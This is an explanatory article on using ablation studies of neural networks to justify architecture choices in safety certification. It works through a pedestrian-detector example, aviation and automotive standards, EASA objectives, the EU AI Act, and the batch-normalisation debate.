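# Ablation Studies as Evidence for Neural Network Structure in Safety-Critical Design

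## What is an ablation study, and why would a safety engineer want one?

An ablation study is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system and compares the result with the original. In machine learning, the system is usually an artificial neural network, and the part may be a layer, a branch or a set of connections. Researchers run these studies to find out how much a part contributes. Engineers who want to put a neural network into an aircraft, a car or a medical device can also use them to justify the network's structure, because someone will ask why it has that structure and the engineers can't derive most of it.

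### What people choose and what training sets

A neural network is a mathematical function that chains together many small, similar steps. Each step, a unit, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function f, for instance one that turns every negative value into zero:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Units form layers, and each layer works on the outputs of earlier ones. A pedestrian detector takes in pixel values and outputs a list of boxes around people.

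People choose a neural network's architecture, or structure: how many layers it has, how wide each one is and how they connect. A component is any part of the architecture that someone can remove or replace as a unit. People also choose the training data and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. *Tools and Methods for Distributed and Large-Scale Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Sheikholeslami, 2025) compares such settings to knobs. The weights themselves come from training. They start as random numbers, and each of many training steps runs some examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a run, so training the same architecture with two seeds produces two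 different networks.

A small example shows which parts of a neural network people design and which parts training sets. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. They chose 784 inputs, one per pixel, followed by a layer of 20 units, a layer of 10, and 10 outputs, one per digit. Training on 60,000 example images then set the 15,980 weights between these layers, none of which is a rule about what a seven looks like. The trained network classified 94.64% of 10,000 new images correctly.

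A network's weights do not explain its output the way an ordinary program's code does, where a reader can find where a piece of information is stored and which instruction uses it. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) calls the program's kind of storage explicit. A network stores information implicitly, spread across its weights in a way that nobody designed. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result of training as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher", in which most units seem to perform many distinct functions. By forcing most weights to zero during training, OpenAI obtained small language models in which researchers could trace a simple behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the matching mark, through a handful of parts. But large portions of even those models remained unexplained,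 and an engineer who has to defend a full-size detector cannot count on reading it this way.

### From brains to speech recognisers

The word "ablation" comes from surgery, where it means the removal of tissue. In the 1820s the French physiologist Jean Pierre Marie Flourens cut away successive layers of the cerebellum, mostly in birds. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum as the Organ for the Reproductive Drive* (Eling and Finger, 2019) recounts that the animals stumbled and walked as if drunk, yet seemed unaffected in other ways. Flourens correctly concluded that the cerebellum coordinates movement.

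Ablation worked less well for Flourens on the cerebral hemispheres. The losses there appeared to depend on how much tissue he removed, not where, which suggested that the cortex was much the same throughout. Later experimenters also used ablation but reached the opposite conclusion. According to *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, they placed vision in the occipital lobe at the back of the brain and hearing in the temporal lobe at the side, though their methods still had low resolution.

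Franz Joseph Gall, the anatomist best known for reading character from bumps on the skull, criticised Flourens's experiments. Gall wrongly believed that the cerebellum housed the reproductive instinct, but his objection to Flourens's method holds up better. He argued that if an animal loses a function after losing a piece of brain, it does not follow that the missing piece alone performed the function. The cut may have disturbed neighbouring tissue, and no surgeon can make exactly the same cut twice. In a neural network, anyone can delete exactly the same layer as often as they like, but the problem of disturbing other parts remains almost unchanged.

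Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the word "ablation" into computing in a 1975 tutorial on speech-understanding systems. Those programs combined separate sources of knowledge, for example about sounds, vocabulary and grammar. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken et al., 2025) summarises the argument that people can build every module of such a system deliberately and still not know how much each one contributes, so it makes sense to remove one and measure the effect. Removal works only if the system can keep running, perhaps badly, without the part. If the system would stop working, the experimenter has to swap in a cruder substitute, which is why the definition of an ablation study includes replacement.

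Machine-learning researchers later made the ablation study a familiar part of their papers, typically as a table in which each row reports results for the new network with one of its new features removed. *AutoAblation* (Sheikholeslami, Meister and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the practice. For a model M with k components, the configuration C(M, {m}) is M trained without the components in the set {m}. If M consists of a convolution layer c₁, a pooling layer p₁, a second convolution layer c₂ and a final dense layer d₁, then C(M, {c₁, p₁}) is the network trained with only c₂ and d₁. A study is a set of such configurations, with one trial for each. The most common policy, called leave-one-component-out, removes a single component per trial and requires k more training runs on top of the original.

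That burden is one reason ablation studies are less widespread than their reputation suggests. Sheikholeslami and colleagues observed that a significant part of the research community still considered them unnecessary, and that researchers could credit a gain to their own changes without testing any of them separately. The term has also broadened. Hütten and colleagues found it applied to tuning settings, removing modules, rerouting information inside a network and disturbing the input images.

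### Two experiments under one name

The word "ablation" refers to two experiments used to answer different questions, and much confusion in safety arguments comes from using the result of one to answer the other's question. A small invented example shows the difference.

Suppose a car uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. One branch of the network processes the camera image. The designers have added a second branch, the depth branch, which processes distance measurements from a laser scanner, and a later layer merges the two. They want to know how much the depth branch contributes to detection. They have agreed in advance on an endpoint, the quantity they will use to compare variants of the network. It is the miss rate, the share of pedestrians in a test set that the network fails to detect. The complete network misses 40 out of 1,000.

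For a retraining ablation, the designers build a network without the depth branch and train it from scratch on the same camera images, so all its weights are fitted to working without distance measurements. Suppose this camera-only network misses 46 pedestrians in a thousand, six more than the network with the depth branch. This comparison tests the choice to include the depth branch, because the team could have built either network.

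In a fixed-weight ablation, the designers force the output of the complete network's depth branch to zero and rerun the test without further training. Suppose the network now misses 310. This result shows what the trained network relies on. Its merging layer has weights that suit two streams of information, and one stream is now all zeros.

Both results are correct, and they are not in conflict. A designer who quoted only the 310 would make the depth branch look indispensable, when a camera-only design would have done nearly as well. A designer who quoted only the 46 would hide the fact that this particular car becomes dangerous if the depth signal drops out. (Even for that second purpose the experiment is a rough guide, since a broken scanner may deliver plausible nonsense and not tidy zeros.)

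The opposite result is also possible. Suppose silencing the depth branch raises the misses only from 40 to 42, while the retrained camera-only network misses 70. The trained network's camera weights do the job almost alone, but training without the depth branch failed to find weights as good. In that case the branch would have helped the network learn, and the designers might consider leaving it out of the car after training.

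Such disagreements occur in real networks. DETR finds and labels objects in pictures; its encoder processes the image and its decoder then picks out the objects. In DETR's original paper, removing the whole encoder before training lowered average precision, a standard detection score, by 3.9 percentage points. From that paper's ablations, Hütten and colleagues predicted that the encoder's attention layers, which let each region of the image draw on the others, would matter less than the decoder's. They then zeroed half of the weights in one set of attention layers at a time in a trained DETR. Contrary to their prediction, the encoder was the most sensitive part. Damaging it lowered a measure of how well the predicted boxes fit the objects by 39 points. The sizes of the two losses can't be compared directly because the studies used different scores and different kinds of damage.

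Each experiment can reasonably be called an ablation. A fixed-weight ablation is closer to what Flourens did, and Lillian and colleagues remark that altering a network's layers before training is more like searching through possible designs than like a biological ablation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats disabling units in a trained model as the simplest kind of intervention on a network. It also gives a warning similar to Gall's, that when many units share the work of representing something, losing a few is weak evidence about what those few were for. Experimenters also have to choose what replaces the missing signal, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists zeros, an average over many inputs, random noise and the values from another input as options. Most ablations in machine-learning papers, though, involve retraining, and a safety engineer who has to defend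 a choice of architecture will usually need that kind too.

### What a reviewer wants to know

Certification is the formal decision, by an authority or a body acting for it, that a product meets the safety rules for its use. The authority examines evidence supplied by the applicant rather than redoing the engineering, and it can refuse to certify the product.

In many industries, that evidence is presented in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument divides one broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report. In the car example, the finished network's miss rate would support a claim about performance, while the ablation would support the more modest claim that the depth branch contributes to that performance.

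The amount of evidence needed depends on the assurance level, which sets how rigorous development must be based on how severe a failure could be. Aviation uses five levels, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for functions whose failure has no effect on safety. Stricter levels require more activities and more checking by people independent of the developers.

All of this applies only within an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work, such as city streets below 50 kilometres an hour, by day and by night, in dry weather or rain. The ODD matters to an ablation because the depth branch may look useless if the test set contains only sunny afternoons, even though the car may need it after dark.

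Suppose a reviewer of conventional software, such as a braking program, asks why a block of code discards speed readings above 400 kilometres an hour. The developer shows the reviewer a written requirement that the program reject implausible sensor values. Strict safety rules require developers to trace code to requirements in this way, and code that can't be traced must be explained or deleted.

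The same question about the neural network gets a poorer answer. The requirement to detect pedestrians at 40 metres applies to the network as a whole, and no one can assign a share of it to the third layer. If asked why there are eight layers, the designer will probably say that six did worse and ten did no better. The designer can give a reason for including the depth branch, which is that laser scanners work well in the dark and cameras don't. That reason is sensible, but training doesn't guarantee that the network will use depth that way. The network may use depth mainly to avoid mistaking people on posters for people on the pavement, and gain nothing from it at night.

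The designer now has a reason for including the depth branch and, after a retraining ablation, a measurement of its effect. Together they are more persuasive if the experiment could have shown the reason to be wrong. Splitting the miss rate into day and night would make that possible, provided the designers wrote down beforehand that they expected the benefit at night. Research practice is a poor model here because, as Hütten and colleagues note, authors often run ablations in retrospect to justify a module they have already decided to publish. A safety engineer has more reason to welcome a disappointing result. A depth branch whose removal changes nothing still needs a scanner, calibration, computing time and an analysis of its possible failures, so a reviewer may fairly ask why the design includes it.

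## What do safety rules ask designers to show about a network's structure?

Aviation rules have long required designers to account for every part of a program. DO-178C, the airborne software standard that US and European regulators accept, sets out how to do this. Its checks are designed for code written by people, so regulators and standards committees have had to look for other checks to apply to neural networks. Some of their texts require only a description of the network's architecture, while others also require reasons for it.

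### Accounting for ordinary code

Developers who follow DO-178C turn what the aircraft system needs its software to do into high-level requirements, refine those into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. At the stricter assurance levels, they also record links between all these stages. They use the links to show that every requirement is implemented in code and that every piece of code traces back to a requirement.

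Some requirements do not trace back to a higher-level requirement. Suppose an aircraft's braking program runs on a processor that restarts unless the program resets a timer every 10 milliseconds. The brake specification does not include a timer, so the need to reset it is a derived requirement, one that comes from the design. The developers have to record why it exists. They also pass it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system, because a restart during landing may be a hazard that nobody has considered.

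For structural coverage analysis, the developers then run tests written from the requirements and measure which parts of the code ran. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also produce both outcomes of every decision, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If the program applies the brakes when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot is pressing the pedal, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

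When some code never runs during testing, the developers have to find out why. The tests may be incomplete, or someone may have forgotten to write down a requirement. The code may belong to another version of the aircraft, in which case the developers must show that it can't run by accident in this one. If no requirement calls for the code, they normally delete it. An ablation study can give developers similar reason to suspect that no requirement calls for a component of a neural network.

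### Why the checks fail on learned weights

The program that runs a network like the digit recogniser Meyes and colleagues trained is little more than a short loop over the network's units. A developer can correctly link each line to a requirement such as "compute the weighted sum", but these links are nearly useless because what the network can do depends on its weights, and the developer cannot trace any particular weight to a requirement.

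Structural coverage works less well. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Stricter forms of coverage add little. Suppose the program's only decision is to turn negative sums into zero. All the units share that code, so one image that produces both a positive and a negative sum covers both outcomes. An engineer could instead ask for tests of every combination of active and inactive units, but the digit recogniser has 30 units between its inputs and outputs, which allows about a billion combinations, and no requirement specifies which of them should occur.

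The analysis can also no longer expose unwanted parts. The depth branch in the previous section's pedestrian detector runs on every image, so coverage would be complete even if the branch did nothing to help find pedestrians.

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set out these problems in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a statement of concerns. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's later presentation to the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains that humans design conventional software for other humans to read and audit, while machine learning produces a low-level design that nobody can trace directly to what the aircraft needs.

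Developers can still trace how a particular set of weights was produced. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a chain of records that runs from the raw data through preparation and training to the exact model installed in the aircraft. An investigator can use these records to find the source of a fault, such as a batch of wrongly labelled images, but not to find out why the network has eight layers.

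### What EASA's objectives require

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning, which lists objectives for applicants to meet. EASA describes them as a first usable set and does not call them definitive guidance, but it can already apply them to individual certification projects. The objectives cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them.

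The concept paper centers on learning assurance, EASA's term for the planned activities that give confidence in a trained model. The applicant must show that errors in the learning process have been identified and that the model meets its requirements, tolerates disturbances and works on unseen data. Most of the objectives concern data and tests, but those in the table relate more directly to structure. The prefix LM stands for learning management, RU for the reuse of existing models and EXP for explainability.

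| Objective | What the applicant has to do | What it yields about structure |
|---|---|---|
| LM-01 | Describe the model's architecture | A description |
| LM-02 | Set requirements for the learning process, including the selection of the model and its explainability | Criteria for the choice |
| LM-06 | Document pruning, quantisation and similar changes, and assess their effect | A comparison before and after |
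| LM-07-SL | Account for the bias-variance trade-off when choosing a type of model | A reason for the choice |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of learning | A measure of how far results vary |
| RU-03 | Analyse the unused functions of a bought-in model and deactivate them | A reason to switch parts off |
| EXP objectives | Establish who needs explanations and provide suitable methods | Sometimes a reason for a more readable design |

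LM-01 is the easiest to satisfy. For the pedestrian detector, a diagram showing the two branches, the layer that merges them, and the size of each layer would meet most of the objective. LM-02 is harder because it concerns the reasons for choosing a model. If the designers write down that detection must remain reliable at night and that engineers must be able to inspect each sensor's contribution, a reviewer can compare the two-branch design with those criteria. A requirement that merely repeats the design ("the detector shall have two branches") would give the reviewer no separate criterion to compare it with.

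LM-07-SL comes closest to requiring a reason for the size of a network. The last two letters stand for supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. Imagine that designers train one architecture many times, each time on a different sample of data, and ask every resulting network to estimate the same quantity. The expected squared error of an estimate has three parts:

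expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the truth. Variance measures how far the estimates scatter around their average. Noise is the error that no model could avoid. Suppose a pedestrian stands 40 metres away and noise is negligible. Networks with a small architecture estimate 37 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, so their expected squared error is 3² + 1² = 10. Networks with a larger architecture are right on average but have a standard deviation of 4 metres, so their expected squared error is 0² + 4² = 16. The small architecture has the lower expected squared error here, even though its estimates are 3 metres too short on average.

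EASA argues for simpler models because a larger architecture has more freedom to fit chance patterns in its training data, so it needs a benefit to offset that risk. This presumption has exceptions, since very large networks sometimes work better on new data than medium-sized ones. An applicant therefore has to measure the trade-off for its own design, and a natural way to do so is to compare the proposed network with simpler variants.

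LM-11 concerns the stability of learning, which affects how far designers can trust such a comparison. Learning is unstable if changing the seed or replacing a few training images produces a noticeably different network. In the previous section's example, the camera-only network missed six more pedestrians per thousand than the complete network. If retraining the complete network with another seed can also change the count by six, the designers have learned little about the depth branch.

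LM-06 is the objective in the table that most resembles an ablation. It requires the applicant to assess how pruning and quantisation affect the model, which means comparing the network with a reduced version of itself. Pruning deletes weights or units that seem to contribute little, usually to make a network small enough for the computer on board. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits. If nobody retrains the pruned network, the comparison is effectively a fixed-weight ablation. However, the applicant wants to show that the reduced network still behaves like the original, whereas a designer defending the depth branch wants to show that the network is worse without it.

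RU-03 carries over the DO-178C treatment of code that belongs to another version of the aircraft. A company might buy a detector that recognises 80 kinds of object but need only five. It can easily switch off the other 75 outputs, but it can't remove the layers that served them as it could an unused subroutine, because the five remaining outputs depend on the same layers.

The explainability objectives distinguish engineers and certifiers, who need to trace and justify the model's behaviour, from pilots and controllers, who need to understand its outputs in time to use them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list more interpretable architectures as one way to meet the need for explainability, alongside techniques such as heat maps that mark the parts of an image that influenced an output. When a model's internal logic cannot be fully understood, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the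 remaining risk, so an applicant can keep an opaque architecture and compensate for it elsewhere in the system.

Structure also matters for LM-04, under which applicants should provide quantifiable limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. Some methods calculate this limit from the model's complexity, so an unnecessary layer can weaken the applicant's guarantee.

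### A design that makes the choice of architecture harmless

Some applicants may be able to avoid most of the argument about structure. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compared architectures for a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. The original system looks up its advice in a table, which needs about 4 gigabytes of memory even when heavily reduced, but current flight computers offer hundreds of megabytes. A neural network can learn most of the table using far less memory, but it makes mistakes.

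The safety net is a second, much smaller table that holds the correct advice for every entry the network gets wrong. The aircraft's computer checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. Because the original table is finite, the developers can run the network on every entry and list all the errors. The small table and the network together then match the original table at every point on its grid.

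The researchers worked with simplified, openly available versions of the system, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They varied the number of hidden layers, the number of units in each layer, the function each unit applies and the way the network encodes its output. They trained each of the 120 resulting combinations five times to reduce the influence of chance. Networks with three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 units worked best. Wider layers improved the typical result little further and made results vary much more between training runs. The function that turns negative values into zero matched or beat two alternatives that earlier research had favoured.

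A reviewer might want to see comparisons like these between retrained designs. But Christensen and colleagues argue that every architecture they tried meets EASA's objectives on generalisation and on verification against requirements equally well, since the small table corrects whatever errors remain. A poor architecture needs more memory because the table has more errors to correct. In the finished system for turns, the networks gave the right advice for 99.65% of entries, and the whole package took up less than 5 megabytes. For climbs and descents, they were right for 97.77% of entries, and the package took up 223 megabytes, nearly all of it for the table.

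The method depends on having the right answer for every input. Each network for turns has only 53,792 possible inputs on the grid, and exhaustive checking covers those points but not the positions between them. The researchers estimate that the full specification of the real system for turns would have about 1.2 billion states for each part. No comparable table of right answers exists for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can list every image a camera might record. Its designers must rely on the network to behave well in cases they have never tested, so the reasons for its architecture matter more.

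### From guidance to European rules

EASA is now turning the concept paper into rules. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms of the rulemaking, names Issue 02 as the basis for the rules. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AVweb reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

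The proposed requirements do not depend on a particular technology. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it deliberately limits how critical an AI system may be at first and rules out learning during operation. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a site about drone rules, adds that the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. It also describes a duty to document technical compliance. For example, a manufacturer would have to keep detailed records of its algorithms, data sources and validation results. Such records would allow a design to be inspected, but they need not include the reasons for choosing an algorithm.

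EASA is revising the concept paper. It published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and opened it for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules; and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Christensen and colleagues note that it also renumbers the objectives by technology and development phase. They kept Issue 02 as their main reference because the new text could still change. An applicant who builds an argument around LM-07-SL today should expect to relabel that objective.

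### The joint standard and the American approach

A regulation normally leaves the detailed method to an industry standard. For machine learning in aviation, the committee that wrote the statement of concerns is drafting a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

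The August 2025 draft covered only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and stay fixed afterwards. It applied only up to assurance level C, and the committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA will also initially accept only machine-learning components below those two levels. A network whose failure could be catastrophic therefore has no standard route to approval in Europe, even if its designers can justify its layers.

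As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the draft, developers first set requirements for the machine-learning constituent, which includes the models and the processing of their inputs and outputs, and define its logical architecture. They then build, train and optimise the models. A validation step checks that the requirements and the logical architecture are correct, complete and suitable. Developers must therefore justify the logical architecture, but it covers only how whole models and the surrounding software are arranged. For the pedestrian detector, it would show a camera, a laser scanner and a network. The branches inside the network belong to the later stage of model design.

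The FAA has reservations about the draft because it concentrates on the development process, when the regulator would like more attention to the finished model. In meetings with industry, the FAA named six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and supply evidence:

- how precisely the model's outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
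- its expected error
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

All six concern the data or the behaviour of the trained model, so a designer could satisfy all of them with an architecture found by luck. This has some appeal, because passengers are affected only by how the network behaves. But evidence about behaviour comes from a limited number of tests, and a sound reason for the structure can add confidence about the cases between those tested.

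The FAA also handles individual projects case by case under its existing certification process, and in one of them the applicant gave only a modest account of structure. Collins Aerospace used a compact neural network to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots, who could ignore the advice. The function was at level D, the second least strict. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company gave the FAA an overview of the network's architecture and operational design domain, an account of the data and training procedure, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the network was held to the normal level of rigour.

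*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), an FAA technical report, applies a framework called the Overarching Properties to a function at level A, the strictest level. The framework replaces long lists of activities with three properties. An applicant must show that the developers correctly captured what the system should do, that the system does it, and that any part not required for the intended behaviour has no unacceptable effect. The third property matters most for structure. If a depth branch turned out to be unnecessary, its designers would either remove it or show that keeping it had no unacceptable effect.

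### Cars and other autonomous vehicles

For road vehicles, the closest counterpart is ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on safety and AI published in December 2024. It supplements two older standards, one for hazards caused by electronic failures and another for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but performs too poorly for the situation. If a pedestrian detector misses someone in the rain, that is usually the second kind of hazard.

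Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the selection of AI technologies and of architectural and development measures. An architectural measure can be larger than a component of a network, such as a second detector of a different type or a monitor that detects when the camera image no longer resembles the training data. Developers choose these measures to meet safety requirements already derived for the AI system, so the clause concerns why a measure was chosen as well as what it is. If the requirement limits missed pedestrians after dark and the designers cite the depth branch as the measure that achieves this, a retraining ablation could test that claim.

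UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in April 2020, mainly requires the developer to present a safety case, also called an assurance case, which is an argument for the product's safety supported by evidence. The standard lists topics that the case should address, graded from mandatory to recommended, and lets the developer choose the technology. An independent assessor then examines the case. Both UL 4600 and AMLAS, a University of York method for building such arguments about learned components, influenced the joint aviation standard.

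Under UL 4600, a designer needs evidence for a network's structure when the safety case relies on that structure. For example, the case might claim that the detector tolerates the loss of a sensor because it has two branches. A diagram of the network isn't enough to support this claim, because it contains no argument. The designer doesn't have to justify every layer, however, and a case that rests on test results alone may give the two branches at most a paragraph.

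### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only general law among these texts. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation before they put a system on the market, and its Annex IV lists the contents. The provider must describe how the software components build on one another and fit together, give the rationale and assumptions behind the key design choices, and describe any trade-offs it made to comply with the Act. Because the requirement covers only "key" choices, the provider has to judge which ones need a rationale. The decision to include a depth branch would be hard to leave out, but the width of the third layer might never appear.

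The Act applies to aircraft and cars indirectly. It amended the existing laws for those products so that future rules for them must take its requirements for high-risk systems into account. Article 108 does this for aviation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements, which include technical documentation. Annex IV applies directly to other high-risk systems, such as AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity.

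An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including the two just mentioned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

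## How does an ablation result become an argument for a design choice?

An ablation supplies only a measurement, so designers must build an argument around it when a rule requires the rationale for a design choice. The pedestrian detector with a camera branch and a depth branch missed 40 of 1,000 pedestrians, while a camera-only network trained from scratch missed 46. To justify the depth branch with these numbers, the designers must also explain what the branch is for, why the miss rate is the right thing to measure, and why a reviewer should trust the comparison.

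### The argument and its weak points

The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The designers added the depth branch for a stated purpose: to miss fewer pedestrians, mainly at night.
2. Without the branch, the miss rate is worse.
3. The comparison between the two networks was fair.
4. The result holds throughout the ODD, including at night and in rain.
5. Therefore the designers were right to include the branch.

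A reason to doubt such an argument is called a defeater. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems for the British defence laboratory Dstl, distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a larger test in which the camera-only network misses fewer pedestrians than the full one. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt a claim that may still be true, such as wrong labels in the test set. One way to find defeaters is to write a counter-case, an argument meant to refute the claim.

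The statement of purpose is open to doubt if the designers wrote it after seeing the result, or if it is so vague ("improves perception") that any result would fit. They can address both doubts with a dated record of a specific prediction, for example that the branch will reduce misses at night and make little difference by day.

The miss rate may be the wrong endpoint. The six extra pedestrians might all be standing far away on the opposite pavement, where missing them would endanger nobody. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning for Highly Automated Driving Functions*, ask for a demonstrable correlation between what a test measures and the performance the system must achieve. The designers can provide one by taking the endpoint from a safety requirement, such as a limit on missed pedestrians within braking distance. They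 should also count false alarms, because unnecessary hard braking is dangerous too. They need repeated training runs to show that the difference of six is not just due to chance.

The comparison is unfair if the networks differ in more than the branch. For example, the camera-only network may have had fewer weights or received less tuning. Carefully matching the networks' capacity and tuning effort addresses this.

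A test set may also contain few examples from some parts of the operational design domain (ODD). Of 1,000 pedestrians, for example, only a dozen might appear in the rain at night. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes a worked example in which the developers of a road-sign detector find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. That remedy would be doubtful for the depth branch, because adding rain to a camera image does not change the laser scanner's measurements. If the designers can't collect enough real examples, they can limit the conclusion to the conditions they tested.

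Even if all four premises are true, the argument needs a fifth. The 310 misses with the depth branch silenced show that the car depends on its scanner, so the branch brings a risk as well as a benefit. The fifth premise is that this risk does not outweigh the benefit. Evidence for it has to come from elsewhere in the design, such as a monitor that detects a dead scanner and slows the car.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

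The claim "the depth branch helps" can easily become a stronger one by the time it enters an assurance case. The table distinguishes the original claim from four others.

| Claim | What it means for the detector | What an ablation can show |
|---|---|---|
| The component helps | The network misses fewer pedestrians with the depth branch | A retraining ablation tests this directly |
| The component is necessary | No acceptable detector could do without the branch | Only that the alternatives somebody built did worse |
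| The component works for the stated reason | The branch helps because laser scanners work in the dark | Something, if a wrong reason would have produced a different result |
| Nothing in the structure is superfluous | The detector needs every layer and branch | It can expose a superfluous part but can't show that there are none |
| The structure is safe | The detector's failures pose an acceptable risk | Very little |

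Suppose the safety requirement allows 45 misses per thousand, and the full network passes but the camera-only network fails. The branch may still be unnecessary, because another team might get a camera-only network down to 44 with a better camera or more training images taken at night.

The claim that nothing is superfluous is even harder to support. If two layers can each do the other's job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look superfluous, even though removing both might ruin the detector. A network with eight removable components has 256 possible combinations, and a leave-one-component-out study tests only eight of them besides the original. Even testing all 256 would not show whether a layer of 100 units would work as well with 80.

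Safety depends on the size of the risk, but a comparison shows only how the risk differs between two networks. If the two networks had missed 400 and 406 pedestrians, the difference would again be six, and neither would be safe to use on the road. The most dangerous failures may also be too rare to appear in either count.

An ablation can provide evidence about why a component helps if the designers split the results by condition. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 test pedestrians appear at night, and the full network misses 20 people by day and 20 at night. If the camera-only network misses 20 by day and 26 at night, the result fits the designers' reason for adding the branch. If it misses 26 by day and 20 at night, the branch helps just as much overall, but the designers' reason is wrong. Even a result that fits their reason can leave other explanations open.

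### A real benefit with a wrong explanation

Batch normalisation, one of the most widely used components in deep learning, is a good example. It rescales signals inside a network during training. For a batch of training examples, it takes the values x that reach a given point, calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and passes on

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

where training sets γ and β, so that the next layer can still receive signals on whatever scale works best.

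Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015 to reduce what they called internal covariate shift. Whenever training changes the weights of an early layer, the inputs to later layers change too, so the later layers have to keep adjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that holding the mean and spread of those inputs steady would speed up training. Networks with batch normalisation did train faster, and most researchers accepted the explanation.

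*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) begins with what amounts to a retraining ablation, in which an image classifier was trained with and without batch normalisation. The classifier learned faster and did better on new images when trained with batch normalisation. The covariate-shift explanation predicts this result, but so do other explanations.

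They then tested the explanation by adding random noise after each batch normalisation layer, with a mean and spread that changed at every training step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in the network without batch normalisation. If stable inputs were the source of the benefit, the noise should have removed it. But the noisy network performed almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the one without. The same amount of noise prevented the network without batch normalisation from training at all.

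A further experiment measured the shift directly. Training moves each layer's weights according to a gradient, which gives the direction in which the error changes fastest. Santurkar and colleagues calculated a layer's gradient G, updated all the earlier layers, recalculated the gradient as G′, and measured the shift as the size of the difference, ‖G − G′‖. Networks with batch normalisation had about as much shift as networks without it, or more. In a simplified 25-layer network, there was almost no shift without batch normalisation. With it, G and G′ were nearly unrelated, but the network still performed far better.

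Santurkar and colleagues concluded that batch normalisation helps because it makes the error change more smoothly as the weights move, so a gradient stays reliable over a longer step. Three other ways of rescaling the signals worked about as well, so batch normalisation is useful but not necessary. There are competing explanations for why it helps. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that part of the benefit may come from separating the length of a set of weights from its direction. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes an account based on residual networks, where signals can skip layers. In that account, batch normalisation favours the shorter routes early in training.

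A measured gain can be real even if the explanation for it is wrong, but a wrong explanation becomes dangerous when designers use it to predict what will happen in untested conditions. For example, if they believe that depth measurements help in the dark, they will expect the network's depth branch to help in an unlit tunnel, even if the test set contains no tunnels.

The noise experiment suggests checking such a belief by keeping the component but disrupting the mechanism that supposedly makes it work. The designers could retrain the two-branch network after pairing each camera image with depth measurements from a different scene. If the network still missed only 40 pedestrians, accurate depth information could not be the source of the benefit.

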